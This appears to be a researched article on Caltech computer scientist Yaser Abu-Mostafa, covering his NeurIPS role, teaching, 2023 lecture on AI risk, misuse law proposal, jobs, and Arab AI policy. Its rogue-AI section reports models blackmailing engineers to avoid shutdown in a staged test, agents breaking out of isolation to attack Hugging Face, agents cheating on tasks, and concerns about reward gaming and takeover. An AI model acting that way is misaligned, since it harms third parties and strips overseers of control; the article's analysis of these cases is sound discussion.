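# Yaser Abu-Mostafa's Arabic-language lectures and television interviews on artificial intelligence

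## Abu-Mostafa's career and his Arabic-language appearances

Yaser Abu-Mostafa (born 1957) is an Egyptian-American computer scientist and electrical engineer, and a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He works on machine learning, in which a system adjusts itself to examples instead of having each rule programmed by hand. He is known among researchers as a founder of NeurIPS, the leading conference in artificial intelligence, and more widely for his free online course. He also explains AI to people with no technical background, most prominently in a talk he gave in English on 24 May 2023 as part of the Watson Lectures, Caltech's public lecture series.

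Searches under Abu-Mostafa's Arabic name (ياسر أبو مصطفى), and for Al Jazeera, the Egyptian channel DMC and Cairo University, found no confirmed lecture, television interview or podcast in Arabic, and no Arabic press coverage of him. The searches did not cover Arabic podcasts, Gulf universities, associations of Egyptian-American scholars or regional prizes, so he could have spoken in Arabic in any of those settings. The only verifiable information so far about his public role comes from his career in the United States.

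### From Cairo to the first NeurIPS

Abu-Mostafa earned his first degree at Cairo University in 1979, a master's in electrical engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 1981 and a doctorate at Caltech in 1983, according to Caltech's *Yaser S. Abu-Mostafa*. His thesis won the Clauser Prize, which Caltech gives for the most original doctoral work. He joined the Caltech faculty in 1983 and became a full professor in 1994. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, he says that he has spent two-thirds of his life at Caltech and that the most enjoyable thing in his life is turning a vague idea into a finished product.

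AI was an awkward specialty for a young professor in 1983. Abu-Mostafa told Kimm Fesenmaier that nobody admitted to working in it because it "had promised much and delivered little". In *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*, Fesenmaier traces the change to John Hopfield, then a Caltech professor and later a Nobel laureate. In 1982 Hopfield published a computer model which showed that artificial neural networks were feasible. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training sets the strength of each connection, which is stored as a number.

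Abu-Mostafa did theoretical work on Hopfield's networks and organised a workshop on them at Caltech, which 75 people attended. Fesenmaier dates the workshop to 1982, but also describes two more years of small gatherings before a larger meeting in 1986, which would fit a date nearer 1984. Caltech Magazine's *The Roots of Neural Networks* places the growth of the community around the middle of the decade. Demetri Psaltis, Abu-Mostafa's former doctoral adviser, hosted the 1986 meeting in Santa Barbara with Bell Labs. About 150 scientists came, and Abu-Mostafa remembers it as the moment "we realized this is serious business".

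The first official conference, named Neural Information Processing Systems, or NIPS, followed in Denver in November 1987. Ed Posner, a Caltech professor and chief technologist of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was general chairman. Abu-Mostafa was program chairman, responsible for selecting the papers. In his own account, Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)*, he explains that the name used "Information Processing" rather than "Computation" because the sponsor was the information theory group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. The organisers had planned to hold the conference in Boulder but moved it to Denver at the last minute. They nearly dropped the name because "nip" had once been an ethnic slur, but kept it because that use had died out. Many years later, another unwelcome association with the acronym led to the change to NeurIPS.

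He was strict about which papers to accept. He wanted to reject one by one of the conference's own organisers, but Posner overruled him, saying "you can't go through life like this". Abu-Mostafa says that was the only time anyone overruled him on the program. He also insisted that posters, which authors pin up and explain to passers-by, should rank equally with talks. To make the point, he presented his only paper, on the relation between entropy and connectivity in neural networks, as a poster.

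Around 600 scientists attended the first conference, Fesenmaier reports, including biologists and mathematicians as well as computer scientists and engineers. Abu-Mostafa had invited Carver Mead to open with the engineering side of neural networks and Terry Sejnowski with the biological side. The thirty-eighth conference, in Vancouver in December 2024, had more than 16,000 registrants, and nearly 3,000 more online. Abu-Mostafa told Fesenmaier that every breakthrough of the intervening 37 years "was presented at NeurIPS". As a founder, he was being generous, since one of Fesenmaier's examples is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat human champions at the board game Go, which DeepMind first described in the journal *Nature*. But the conference is undoubtedly central to the field, and he undoubtedly helped start it.

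### The course and the textbook

Abu-Mostafa's reputation outside the profession began with his teaching. Caltech's undergraduates gave him their teaching award in 1986, 1989 and 1991, and its graduate students gave him theirs in 1995 and 2002. In 1996 he received the Richard P. Feynman Prize, Caltech's prize for excellence in teaching. In 2005 the Hertz Foundation, which funds American doctoral students in the sciences, named a permanent fellowship after him.

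His machine learning course became the first that Caltech broadcast live in full. He gave his reasons in *Learning from Data*, an English interview with *ENGenious*, the magazine of Caltech's engineering division. Before making the course, he looked at what other universities and companies offered online and thought many had lowered the level to attract followers. He kept his at the level of the classroom course, with real students in the room and graded homework for those at home ("It's not a video game"). Because he believed that people follow an argument at about the speed a lecturer writes on a board, he prepared almost 3,000 slides that build up line by line. He was most surprised by the response from people who already knew the subject. Some of his views were outside the mainstream of machine learning, and the recorded lectures introduced his peers to them.

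In the interview, given years before ChatGPT, he also explained machine learning in plain terms. He said it enables computers "to learn from experience". In supervised learning, the most common form, researchers can, for example, train an algorithm on images of cells already marked as cancerous or healthy, and it learns which features of shape, size and colour go with cancer. In reinforcement learning, the machine learns by trial and error. A robot, for example, tries different limb movements and keeps those that succeed. He warned that more computing power can make the result worse. If a very flexible model has only a small sample to learn from, it will fit coincidences in that sample as if they were real connections. He described this problem, called overfitting, as the main concern of the mathematical theory.

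In his view, the data limit what machine learning can do, because it "does not create information". Data can also stand in for expertise. He told the magazine about consulting for a women's fashion company, where his system recommended clothes he had never seen to women he had never met, and customers preferred its choices to those of professional stylists. He said he did not need to know anything about fashion, only how to extract the right information from the right data.

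The large language models behind ChatGPT and its competitors extend the same idea. Each is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

A textbook, also called *Learning from Data*, grew out of the lectures. Abu-Mostafa's Caltech profile calls him its author, while edX's *Yaser S. Abu-Mostafa* more accurately calls him a co-author. According to the Caltech profile, the book is one of Amazon's bestsellers in machine learning and has repeatedly ranked first there in all of computer science.

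According to the same profile, the course has had more than 8 million views on YouTube and other servers, a total that counts a viewer again for each lecture watched. Caltech's *Teaching* reports more than a million online participants but does not define "participant". Either figure is large for a course with this much mathematics. He has taught the course on campus for decades, to a little over 3,000 students in total.

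He has continued to do research alongside the teaching, and much of it is now medical. Caltech lists an ultrasound device that measures the full waveform of a patient's blood pressure without calibration, a project to detect heart failure from videos of a simple breathing test, and a method for finding tiny clots in the bloodstream before they cause a stroke. A newer project aims at a foundation model for cardiology, a general system that others could adapt to particular tasks, using more than 100 terabytes of data from a large American hospital. He has also returned to an older interest, "learning from hints", in which researchers turn something they already know about a problem into artificial examples and add these to the real ones. (If a picture shows a cat, for instance, so does its mirror image, and the system can train on both.)

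### His standing in the Arab world

These facts do not show how well Arabic-speaking audiences know him. The course with 8 million views is in English, and Caltech does not break the views down by country or language. Abu-Mostafa told ENGenious that the course had a large international following and that there was "no language barrier", because YouTube could translate it automatically. Arabic speakers who don't know English could follow the lectures with translated captions, but it is unknown how many did. A technical course would also reach students and engineers much more than the general public that watches television interviews.

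The honours on his Caltech profile all come from American institutions. The profile mentions several keynote lectures at international conferences but does not say where he gave them, and it names no Arabic talk. This is only weak evidence that he gave none, because the profile is a short English page about his research, teaching and companies, and a professor might easily leave interviews with Egyptian television off it. His Cairo degree and his part in founding NeurIPS would make him an obvious guest for an Arabic broadcaster, but they do not confirm that he appeared on one. Coverage in the Egyptian press or an invitation from an Arab university would be much better evidence of a following in the region, but neither has been found so far.

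Abu-Mostafa's first name is also spelled Yasser in Latin letters, and his surname Abou Mostafa, so further searches need to include these variants. Notes to an Arabic podcast of March 2025, titled "Insights on AI and Its Future", appear to cover remarks by Mo Gawdat, the Egyptian author and former Google executive, not the missing interview with Abu-Mostafa. Yaser Al-Onaizan, who also works in AI, is a different person.

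## How he explains AI and its dangers

Abu-Mostafa gave his fullest explanation of AI for a general audience in English, at Caltech's Beckman Auditorium on 24 May 2023. He had planned the talk before ChatGPT came out. According to Caltech's *Watson Lecture* (2022), he was due to give it online under the same title on 9 February 2022, but the university cancelled it. The abstract, which appeared in Bay Area Science's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dealt mostly with the history of how AI had come to beat people at some of their own games and what Caltech had contributed. The talk was also meant to put the hype about AI, "both positive and negative", in scientific perspective.

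By the time Abu-Mostafa spoke, ChatGPT had been out for almost six months and the publicity had changed. In *Watson Lecture on May 24* (2023), Caltech promised that the science would help people steer between predictions of doom and boasts that AI would fix everything, including when they considered legislation and investment. Abu-Mostafa said he wanted people to know what to fear and also "what we are unjustifiably afraid of". His suspicion of hype predated the public alarm of 2023, but ChatGPT gave it a much larger audience.

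The lecture ran for 64 minutes, and Caltech lists it as the most watched Watson Lecture of the series' centennial season. The university also hosts nine short excerpts, including the three-minute "Why learning?" and "Too fast?" and the six-minute "Rogue AI". As with his course, viewers can turn on automatically translated subtitles. No comparable talk in Arabic is known, so these subtitles are the closest thing to an Arabic version.

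Caltech later published a question-and-answer text adapted from the lecture and edited for clarity and length. Most of the views below come from it. Long stretches read like a university's prose and others like speech, so the wording may not always be his. The blunter sentences are probably closer to what he said in the lecture.

### Why machines learn from examples

The question-and-answer text begins its history of AI with brute force, in which programmers tried to provide in advance for every situation the machine might face. This worked for chess and for the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but such a system could not adapt to anything its programmers had left out. In the 1980s, researchers drew inspiration from the brain and turned to machine learning.

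One of his examples is face recognition. A programmer who tried to write rules for it would soon get stuck. A rule might use the distance between a woman's eyes, but that measurement changes when she turns her head, and other rules fail when she puts on glasses or grows older. People recognise their friends without being able to write down how they do it.

The alternative is to collect many photographs and label each with the right name. In the standard procedure, a neural network starts with arbitrary connection strengths, so its first guesses are worthless. For each photograph it produces a probability for every name on the list. The training program compares these with the label and calculates a single number, the error, which is large if the network gave the right name a low probability. It then works out how the error would change if each connection were slightly stronger or weaker,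 and adjusts them all a little in the direction that reduces it:

new strength = old strength − (step size × slope of the error)

The program repeats this over the whole collection, often many times. The developers then test the network on new photographs. If it does well only on the old ones, it has memorised them without learning to recognise anybody.

The contrast between brute force and learning explains to a newcomer why anyone would give up writing rules, but it simplifies the history somewhat. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and its Watson system won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, both long after the 1980s. Deep Blue's programmers had not foreseen every position, either; the machine searched about 200 million a second. Watson used machine learning to weigh its candidate answers. Brute force and learning overlapped for decades, and some of the best systems combined them.

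A face recogniser is a discriminative model, which sorts its inputs into categories. ChatGPT is a generative model. It learns the patterns in its training data well enough to produce new material of the same kind. The question-and-answer text mentions that generative models can produce images, text and new molecular structures that might become drugs.

A viewer's notes on the lecture, *AI: The Good, Bad, and Ugly* (2026), list several "lucky breaks" that help explain why the method works as well as it does. Training almost never finds the best possible set of connection strengths, but a fairly good set is enough. Very large networks can cope with new material, although the older theory predicted that they would memorise their training examples instead. Some abilities appear only once a network reaches a certain size. The notes do not separate Abu-Mostafa's points from the viewer's own additions,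 and some of the material must be the viewer's because it concerns a Llama model that Meta released in 2024.

If the point about large networks is his, it qualifies his earlier warning about overfitting. According to the notes, language is highly repetitive and structured, so even an enormous network may not be too big for the patterns it has to learn. The point also matters for the argument about rogue AI below. Researchers' theory had not led them to expect these systems to succeed, and they may be equally unprepared for other things the systems learn.

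The question-and-answer text goes too far when it says that modern AI models "closely mimic the human brain's functionality", because artificial units resemble brain cells only loosely. Abu-Mostafa seems to have been more guarded in an interview that Daniel (2024) summarised in English that July, in *Machine learning expert Yaser Abu-Mostafa is really excited about decoding the DNA*. He expected machine learning to do great things for medicine and said he "wouldn't be surprised" if it solved all the mysteries of DNA, but he thought that AI still fell short of human-like intelligence. One of the summary's key points is that AI "remains a simulation, not intelligence". That judgement applied to the systems of mid-2024, which are far weaker than today's.

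### Whether AI is moving too fast

According to the viewer's notes, Abu-Mostafa said in the lecture that AI is moving much faster than the industrial revolution did, and may compress a transformation that would have taken a century into a few decades. People and institutions would then have far less time to adjust, which could be an argument for slowing down. In the question-and-answer text, he says this speed is a problem for governments because the technology changes faster than the rules and policymakers' understanding of it. He adds that medicine and self-driving cars need different rules, and that no country can regulate AI alone because companies, universities and open-source programmers develop it worldwide.

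He nevertheless opposed a halt. Two months before the lecture, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Abu-Mostafa objected to any moratorium because "the good guys will abide by it and the bad guys will not". The bad guys would gain a head start, he argued, and the world would lose the responsible researchers whose work counters theirs.

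This argument assumes that the bad guys could carry on without the good ones. That does not fit well with his case against rogue AI, which stresses how much human labour, money and infrastructure AI development takes. If it takes that much, an ordinary criminal could not build a leading model during a pause, and governments would have only a modest number of large developers to watch. The argument is much more convincing about a rival state, which could afford to continue in secret. But the problem then is verification, which a moratorium with inspections might solve.

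It also assumes that danger comes from bad intentions. Many supporters of a pause feared that well-meaning developers would build something they could not control, and having the good guys ahead does not address that fear.

Abu-Mostafa objected to halting AI development, not to regulation itself. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and is a prominent voice on AI's dangers, compares AI development to an accelerator. "Regulation is like the steering wheel," he says in remarks that R&D World quotes. Abu-Mostafa could accept most of that comparison. He wanted a worldwide research effort modeled on LIGO, the physics collaboration that detected gravitational waves, so that "a handful of entities" would not decide the future of AI. He did not explain in the question-and-answer text how such a project would pay for its computers. According to the viewer's notes, the lead moved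 from universities to industry because breakthroughs now require enormous computing power.

### The argument about rogue AI

Asked whether he worries about AI systems going rogue, Abu-Mostafa called the threat speculative. He said that AI has no consciousness or desires, and "no good intentions, no bad intentions". "It learns what you teach it, period," he said. He argued that each system stays within the tasks its designers gave it. He also said that people must gather the data, adjust the algorithms and run the machines, and that AI systems cannot get these resources by themselves.

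He limited the claim to AI "as it exists today", so it is fair to judge it first against the AI of May 2023. His point about specific tasks was already doubtful, since ChatGPT could both draft a contract and correct a computer program. His point about resources was stronger. Hobbyists had begun that spring to connect language models to the internet and let them work through tasks unattended, but the results were clumsy and posed little threat.

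The point about intentions is harder to assess, and it may matter less than he supposed. An AI system is rogue if it acts against the intentions of the people who built or run it, whether or not it has intentions of its own. A hiring tool that Amazon tried out is a mundane example. According to Colorado Lawyer, the company supplied résumés and information about which employees had succeeded. From these the tool learned a correlation between success and gender, which Amazon presumably didn't mean to teach it.

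In a July 2025 interview, Hinton gave the more alarming example of language models that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). The best-known case came from a test that Anthropic staged with a fictional engineer, so nobody was in danger. Still, it is unlikely that anyone set out to teach the model blackmail. A network trained on a vast amount of human writing will encounter many examples of it, so "what you teach it" includes far more than its teachers have read.

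The claim about resources became outdated in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents gained access to computers their operators had not authorised them to use, whether or not they desired it.

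The break-in was an extreme case, but smaller violations are common in tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on how often AI agents cheat at tasks across 25 test scenarios. The best model cheated in 0.8% of runs and the worst in 62.8%. These rates don't measure everyday use, and cheating at a task is far less serious than a catastrophe. But they do show that several leading developers have failed to teach their systems not to cheat, which they surely wanted to do.

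Abu-Mostafa could reply that none of this reveals a machine with aims of its own. Developers often train agents by rewarding high scores, and METR found that the main motive for the attack seemed to be to learn how the evaluators scored. On this reading, the agents had learned exactly what people taught them, and the fault lay in badly specified training. Gray Swan's figures give the reply some support, because we would expect models to differ less if cheating were in the nature of AI. The best model's low rate also suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

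The reply is a good defence of the slogan, but it makes the slogan less reassuring, since Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whichever explanation is right. Which explanation is right matters mainly for the remedy. If the fault is a poor scoring rule, a better rule should fix it. But if training has left a system with a lasting aim, such as getting high scores by any available means, the system may pursue that aim in situations its developers didn't consider, and may behave well only while they are watching. Such an aim would also have come from training, so "aims of its own" and "badly specified training" are not really alternatives. The attack on Hugging Face fits both descriptions, since presumably nobody had rewarded the agents for breaking into another company.

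This brings Abu-Mostafa close to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, whose expectations are far darker. Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is the same problem as the badly specified training in the reply. Christiano's worry does not depend on machines having desires in any richer sense, so Abu-Mostafa's remark about intentions does not answer it.

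They would still disagree about how far the problem can go. A takeover would require systems that can keep control of computers, money and people against determined opposition, and developers who fail to correct them in time. Abu-Mostafa's point about human control of resources is the relevant objection. The Hugging Face attack weakens it but doesn't refute it, because although the agents got in, people discovered the attack and investigated it. Neither METR's findings nor Gray Swan's figures imply a date three years away. Such forecasts are personal judgements. In the 2025 interview, Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20% and rejected the more optimistic view of Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks.

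It is not known whether Abu-Mostafa has revised his own judgement. The Daniel interview of July 2024 is his latest known statement on the general state of AI, and no statement from 2025 or 2026 on its risks has been found. In July 2026 his home page still featured the 2023 lecture, alongside news of his research.

### Misuse and the law he proposed

Abu-Mostafa regarded misuse as the "more immediate and practical concern", giving autonomous weapons, surveillance and misinformation as examples. According to Fortune, Hinton also distinguishes between the risk posed by the technology itself and the harm people with bad intent can do with it. Unlike Abu-Mostafa, he takes both seriously, and ranking misuse first is no reason to dismiss the risk from the technology itself.

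Abu-Mostafa's 2023 warning of an "explosion of AI-related crimes in the coming years" has proved largely right. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

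The attackers used models that legitimate developers had already made and did not build leading models of their own, so the moratorium on development would have done little to help them get ahead. It also would not have taken the existing models away from them.

The evidence on biological misuse is more reassuring, at least for slightly older models. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A possible reason is that laboratory work takes manual skill as well as information, whereas an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack itself because all the work happens on computers. The trial did not test newer models, or whether any model could help a trained biologist. Abu-Mostafa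 had not named biology among his examples, so the result doesn't contradict him, but it does show that the danger of misuse has to be judged field by field.

His one concrete proposal for legislation was to make the use of AI in a crime an aggravating circumstance, which would increase the sentence. He compared AI to a gun, which may be legal to carry but brings a robber a much heavier penalty because it puts the victim in greater danger. He intended the measure to "put the brakes" on AI crime until legislators worked out laws for particular offences.

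The idea is attractive because it needs no new regulator or forecast of what AI will be able to do, and it leaves honest developers and users alone. But AI may contribute very little to a crime, whereas a gun makes almost any robbery more dangerous. If a swindler uses a chatbot only to correct the spelling in a letter, it is hard to see why he should serve a longer sentence. A workable statute would probably have to make the penalty depend on whether the AI increased the harm or made the crime easier to commit on a large scale.

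A heavier sentence also deters only people who expect to be caught, and many cybercriminals work from countries that will not extradite them. Ordinary security measures would probably do more good against the attacks the British agency described. The proposal also would not cover rogue AI, because it applies only when a person uses AI to commit a crime. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were not carrying out a criminal's plan. A court could still consider whether OpenAI had been negligent, but that would require a different kind of law, on the duties of developers.

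## Jobs and the Arab world's place in AI

Abu-Mostafa said much less about jobs than about crime. His only known remarks on employment are in English, in Caltech's question-and-answer text from the May 2023 lecture. Searches found nothing by him on the subject in Arabic.

He expected AI to take over routine and repetitive tasks, freeing people for work that needs insight, empathy and creativity, which they might enjoy more. He saw AI's promise in augmenting human abilities, not in replacing them. He named no occupations and offered workers no advice. He gave no timetable for changes to jobs, though he reportedly expected AI to transform society within a few decades, which is about one working life. He told governments only that regulation should address the impact on employment, along with bias and accountability, without holding back technology and growth.

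### Which work is at risk

When programmers had to write every rule, routine jobs were the easiest to automate. Computers took over payrolls early because payroll clerks follow steps that can be written down. But machine learning does not need written rules, so it is not limited to routine work. Abu-Mostafa's fashion system competed successfully with professional stylists, whose job most people would call creative. His account of how AI works suggests a less reassuring answer about jobs than the one he gave.

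A better guide to a job's exposure to AI may be whether it produces many examples to learn from and whether good results are easy to tell from bad ones. By that test, a translator is more exposed than a plumber, who does similar work every day but in a different place each time.

Augmenting workers can also lead to replacing some of them. If AI makes each worker 20% more productive, five can do the work of six. Whether the sixth keeps the job depends on whether customers buy more once the product is cheaper to make. Mahmoud Mohieldin, an Egyptian economist and the UN secretary-general's special envoy on financing sustainable development, puts the possible productivity gain at 13 to 20%, according to the headline of Al-Shorouk's *محمود محيي الدين* (2026). At those rates, a firm whose sales did not grow could manage with about 12 to 17% fewer staff.

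Mohieldin does not assume that growth will bring jobs. In September 2026 he opened a conference on the labour market at Egypt's Institute of National Planning by arguing that sustainable development requires a new look at the relationship between growth and employment (Salem, 2026, *محمود محيي الدين*). In his text, Abu-Mostafa does not address whether growth will bring jobs, or whether employers will want the people AI frees from routine work for the creative work.

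### The evidence on employment

Early American figures show only small job losses from AI. In February, Fortune (2026) put the number of layoffs connected to AI in the previous year at about 55,000, roughly one for every 3,000 people in the American labour force. Unemployment had just fallen to 4.3%. But layoffs are a crude measure. Companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out companies that stop hiring graduates. The figures also predate the stronger models released later in 2026. They are consistent with Abu-Mostafa's optimism, but also with the early stage of much larger losses.

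One of Fortune's examples counts against Abu-Mostafa's view that qualities such as empathy would keep people in work. The software company Salesforce cut 4,000 customer service workers after it introduced AI, and customer service takes empathy, though much of it is repetitive. The article also includes a warning that there will be "a huge problem" unless someone works out how a laid-off driver can become a radiology technician or a nurse's aide. There were not yet signs of retraining on that scale.

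The available evidence for the Arab world is a projection by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The ILO expects only a limited risk of widespread job loss from technologies like generative AI and sees vast scope for improving jobs, according to UN Bahrain's *Navigating the digital and artificial intelligence revolution in Arab labour markets* (2025). This is close to what Abu-Mostafa said, but the ILO adds that the change could deepen existing inequalities, especially for women and older workers. A likely reason for the low risk is that so many people in the region work in construction, domestic service and other manual jobs that a chatbot cannot do. The ILO normally counts Egypt as part of Africa, so the projection may leave out the most populous Arab country.

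Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates press employers to hire citizens, and Georgetown University's *AI and Opportunities for Local Talent in the Gulf* describes these policies as just beginning to make a noticeable difference. If many of the citizens hired start in junior office jobs, AI could remove those jobs soon after they begin to get them.

Egypt may be exposed to job losses through its service exports. Amr Talaat, speaking as Egypt's communications minister, discussed the country's potential to export digital services in EnterpriseAM's *CIT Minister Amr Talaat on how AI is shaking up the economy*. He said every global company had told him that AI "empowers humans". Abu-Mostafa holds the same view, but companies have an obvious reason to say this to a minister. Egypt's service exports include call centres, which do the kind of work that Salesforce cut. A foreign client that replaces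 an Egyptian call centre with software lays off nobody in its own country, so Egypt could lose jobs before the client's country does.

### What Arab countries can contribute

Searches found no statement by Abu-Mostafa, in Arabic or English, on what Arab countries can contribute to AI, what holds them back, or what their students and governments should do. He called for a worldwide research effort modelled on LIGO. Arab countries could take part in it, but he did not mention them.

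Egypt set up a National Council for Artificial Intelligence in 2019, launched its first AI strategy in 2021 and adopted a charter for responsible AI in 2023. A second strategy, released in January 2025, runs to 2030 and aims to make the country a leader in AI in the Middle East and Africa. Farahat (2026), in *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research*, a chapter for the International Science Council, notes that Egypt rose from 65th to 41st of 188 countries in a year in the Government AI Readiness Index, compiled by the consultancy Oxford Insights. Egypt now ranks first in Africa and third in the Middle East and North Africa. The index assesses how ready governments are for AI, so a high rank does not mean that Egyptians are building much of it.

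The strategy lists uses for large language models in eight areas, including legal drafting, medical screening and predicting crop pests. It calls for computing infrastructure, datasets for each priority sector, and models fine-tuned for Arabic. Developers fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as Egyptian court cases. This costs far less than building a model from nothing, so it makes sense for a country without the Gulf states' money, but it leaves Egypt dependent on whoever made the original model.

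Some Egyptian companies already work on local problems. In an interview with the Crown Center for Middle East Studies, Nagla Rizk described Hudhud, an Arabic mobile app that advises farmers through a chatbot and monitors the weather. According to another Al-Shorouk headline, Mohieldin says Egypt is aiming for 30,000 AI specialists and more than 250 companies.

Farahat, a lawyer who led the expert work on UNESCO's assessment of Egypt's readiness, thinks the weak points are mainly in the rules. He wants a comprehensive framework for governing AI, with stronger data protection and ethical standards. He criticises the lack of a specific strategy for AI in science and says researchers have no national guidelines. But he also describes guidelines for higher education and scientific research that the Supreme Council of Universities adopted in February 2025, so the gap may be narrower than he suggests.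 Cairo University, where Abu-Mostafa took his first degree, has had its own policy since 2024. It requires researchers to disclose their use of AI tools and generally forbids students to submit AI-generated work unless they have changed it in a way that shows their own thinking.

*الذكاء الاصطناعي وآثار تطبيقاته على مستقبل التنمية في مصر*, a seminar paper from Egypt's Institute of National Planning, argues that postgraduate students tend to choose topics that matter to foreign countries or institutions instead of local ones, and that accurate data are scarce in many fields. Better rules would not solve either problem. The students' choice is understandable if the scholarships, journals and jobs they hope for are abroad. The government plans a fund with scholarships and grants for young AI researchers, which could change the incentives if the grants are large enough and go to research on local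 problems.

The shortage of data is probably harder to fix. As Abu-Mostafa told ENGenious, machine learning "does not create information." In September 2025 the AI council published a policy for opening up non-sensitive government data, but this will help only where the records are good. An Egyptian team building something like Abu-Mostafa's cardiology model for Egyptian patients would need records on the scale of his American hospital's, and permission to use them, before the skill of its mathematicians mattered much.

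The Gulf states have money for computers and universities. Abu Dhabi has the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which The Deep View calls the first university in the world devoted only to AI. The Emirates have produced the Falcon and Jais language models, and Saudi Arabia has produced ALLaM. Jais and ALLaM were meant to serve Arabic in particular. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

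Making a model good at Arabic takes more than money. People write formal Arabic but speak dialects that differ widely from it and from one another, so a model trained mostly on newspapers may misinterpret the speech of a farmer in Upper Egypt. Egypt could contribute a great deal because it has the largest population of Arabic speakers and many trained engineers. At least in theory, it would suit both sides if the Gulf supplied the computers and Egypt supplied much of the language data and staff.

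It would also resemble Abu-Mostafa's shared research effort on a smaller scale. But it would be hard to achieve because governments increasingly see AI as a source of power over one another. *The world is waging a "Third World War" through Artificial Intelligence* (Abdelwahab, 2026) describes AI as "a defining component of national power" and of a country's capacity for deterrence. Physicists could share LIGO's gravitational-wave results freely because they had little military or commercial use, but few governments would be as willing to share a leading AI model.

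### Other voices in Arabic

On 23 November 2026 Mohieldin gave a lecture at the Egyptian Scientific Institute under almost the same title as Abu-Mostafa's, "The Good, the Bad and the Ugly in AI", probably because both men knew the Western. According to Salem (2026), in *محمود محيى الدين يلقى محاضرة عن الذكاء الاصطناعى بالمجمع العلمى المصرى*, Mohieldin told his audience that AI could raise productivity, improve medical diagnosis and agricultural forecasts, and help to reduce poverty and hunger. Both men have high hopes for medicine, but Abu-Mostafa talks as a scientist about new drugs and the secrets of DNA, while Mohieldin talks about services that a poor country needs now. Mohieldin's audience would have heard much more about what AI might do for Egypt.

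Ahmed ElMahdy, dean of computer science at Nile University, near Cairo, is closer to Abu-Mostafa in outlook. According to Saleh's undated English article *Will AI Replace Tomorrow's Workforce?*, ElMahdy said on the television channel MBC Masr that AI was moving fast but had not surpassed human ingenuity. This is only partly reassuring, because most jobs do not require much ingenuity, so AI can take them over without surpassing humans in it.

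Saleh adds figures from the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, which forecast 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost ones by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. He attributes all of this to AI and related technology, but the Forum's totals cover every trend it considered, including the move to green energy and the ageing of populations. The totals are also global, so they are of little use for judging an Egyptian graduate's prospects. Saleh is Nile University's marketing director, and he ends his article by recommending the university. His advice to choose an education that teaches people to adapt, because no field is safe, is still sensible, and it is more practical than anything in Abu-Mostafa's text.

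Mo Gawdat is much more pessimistic about jobs. Speaking in English on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in August 2025, he rejected the idea that AI will create new jobs to replace those it destroys. It is unclear whether he tells Arabic-speaking audiences the same thing. BriefRead's *The Truth About AI*, a machine-generated summary of his conversation on the Arabic interview programme ABtalks, lists inequality and misinformation among the dangers but does not mention jobs. The summary gets Gawdat's name wrong, so it is weak evidence of what he said. According to the summary, the host stressed the need for Arabic content about AI.

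Abdel Salam Farouk, a guest on an Egyptian talk show in October 2026, argued that it matters more for Egypt and the Arab world to contribute to AI than to use it, according to Al-Dostor's *عبد السلام فاروق* (2026). Mohieldin's examples support the opposite view, since a clinic that diagnoses patients sooner benefits them equally whether the model was built in Egypt or abroad. But if Egypt only buys AI, foreign companies will decide what it costs and how well it handles Egyptian Arabic, and the best-paid jobs in building it will be elsewhere.
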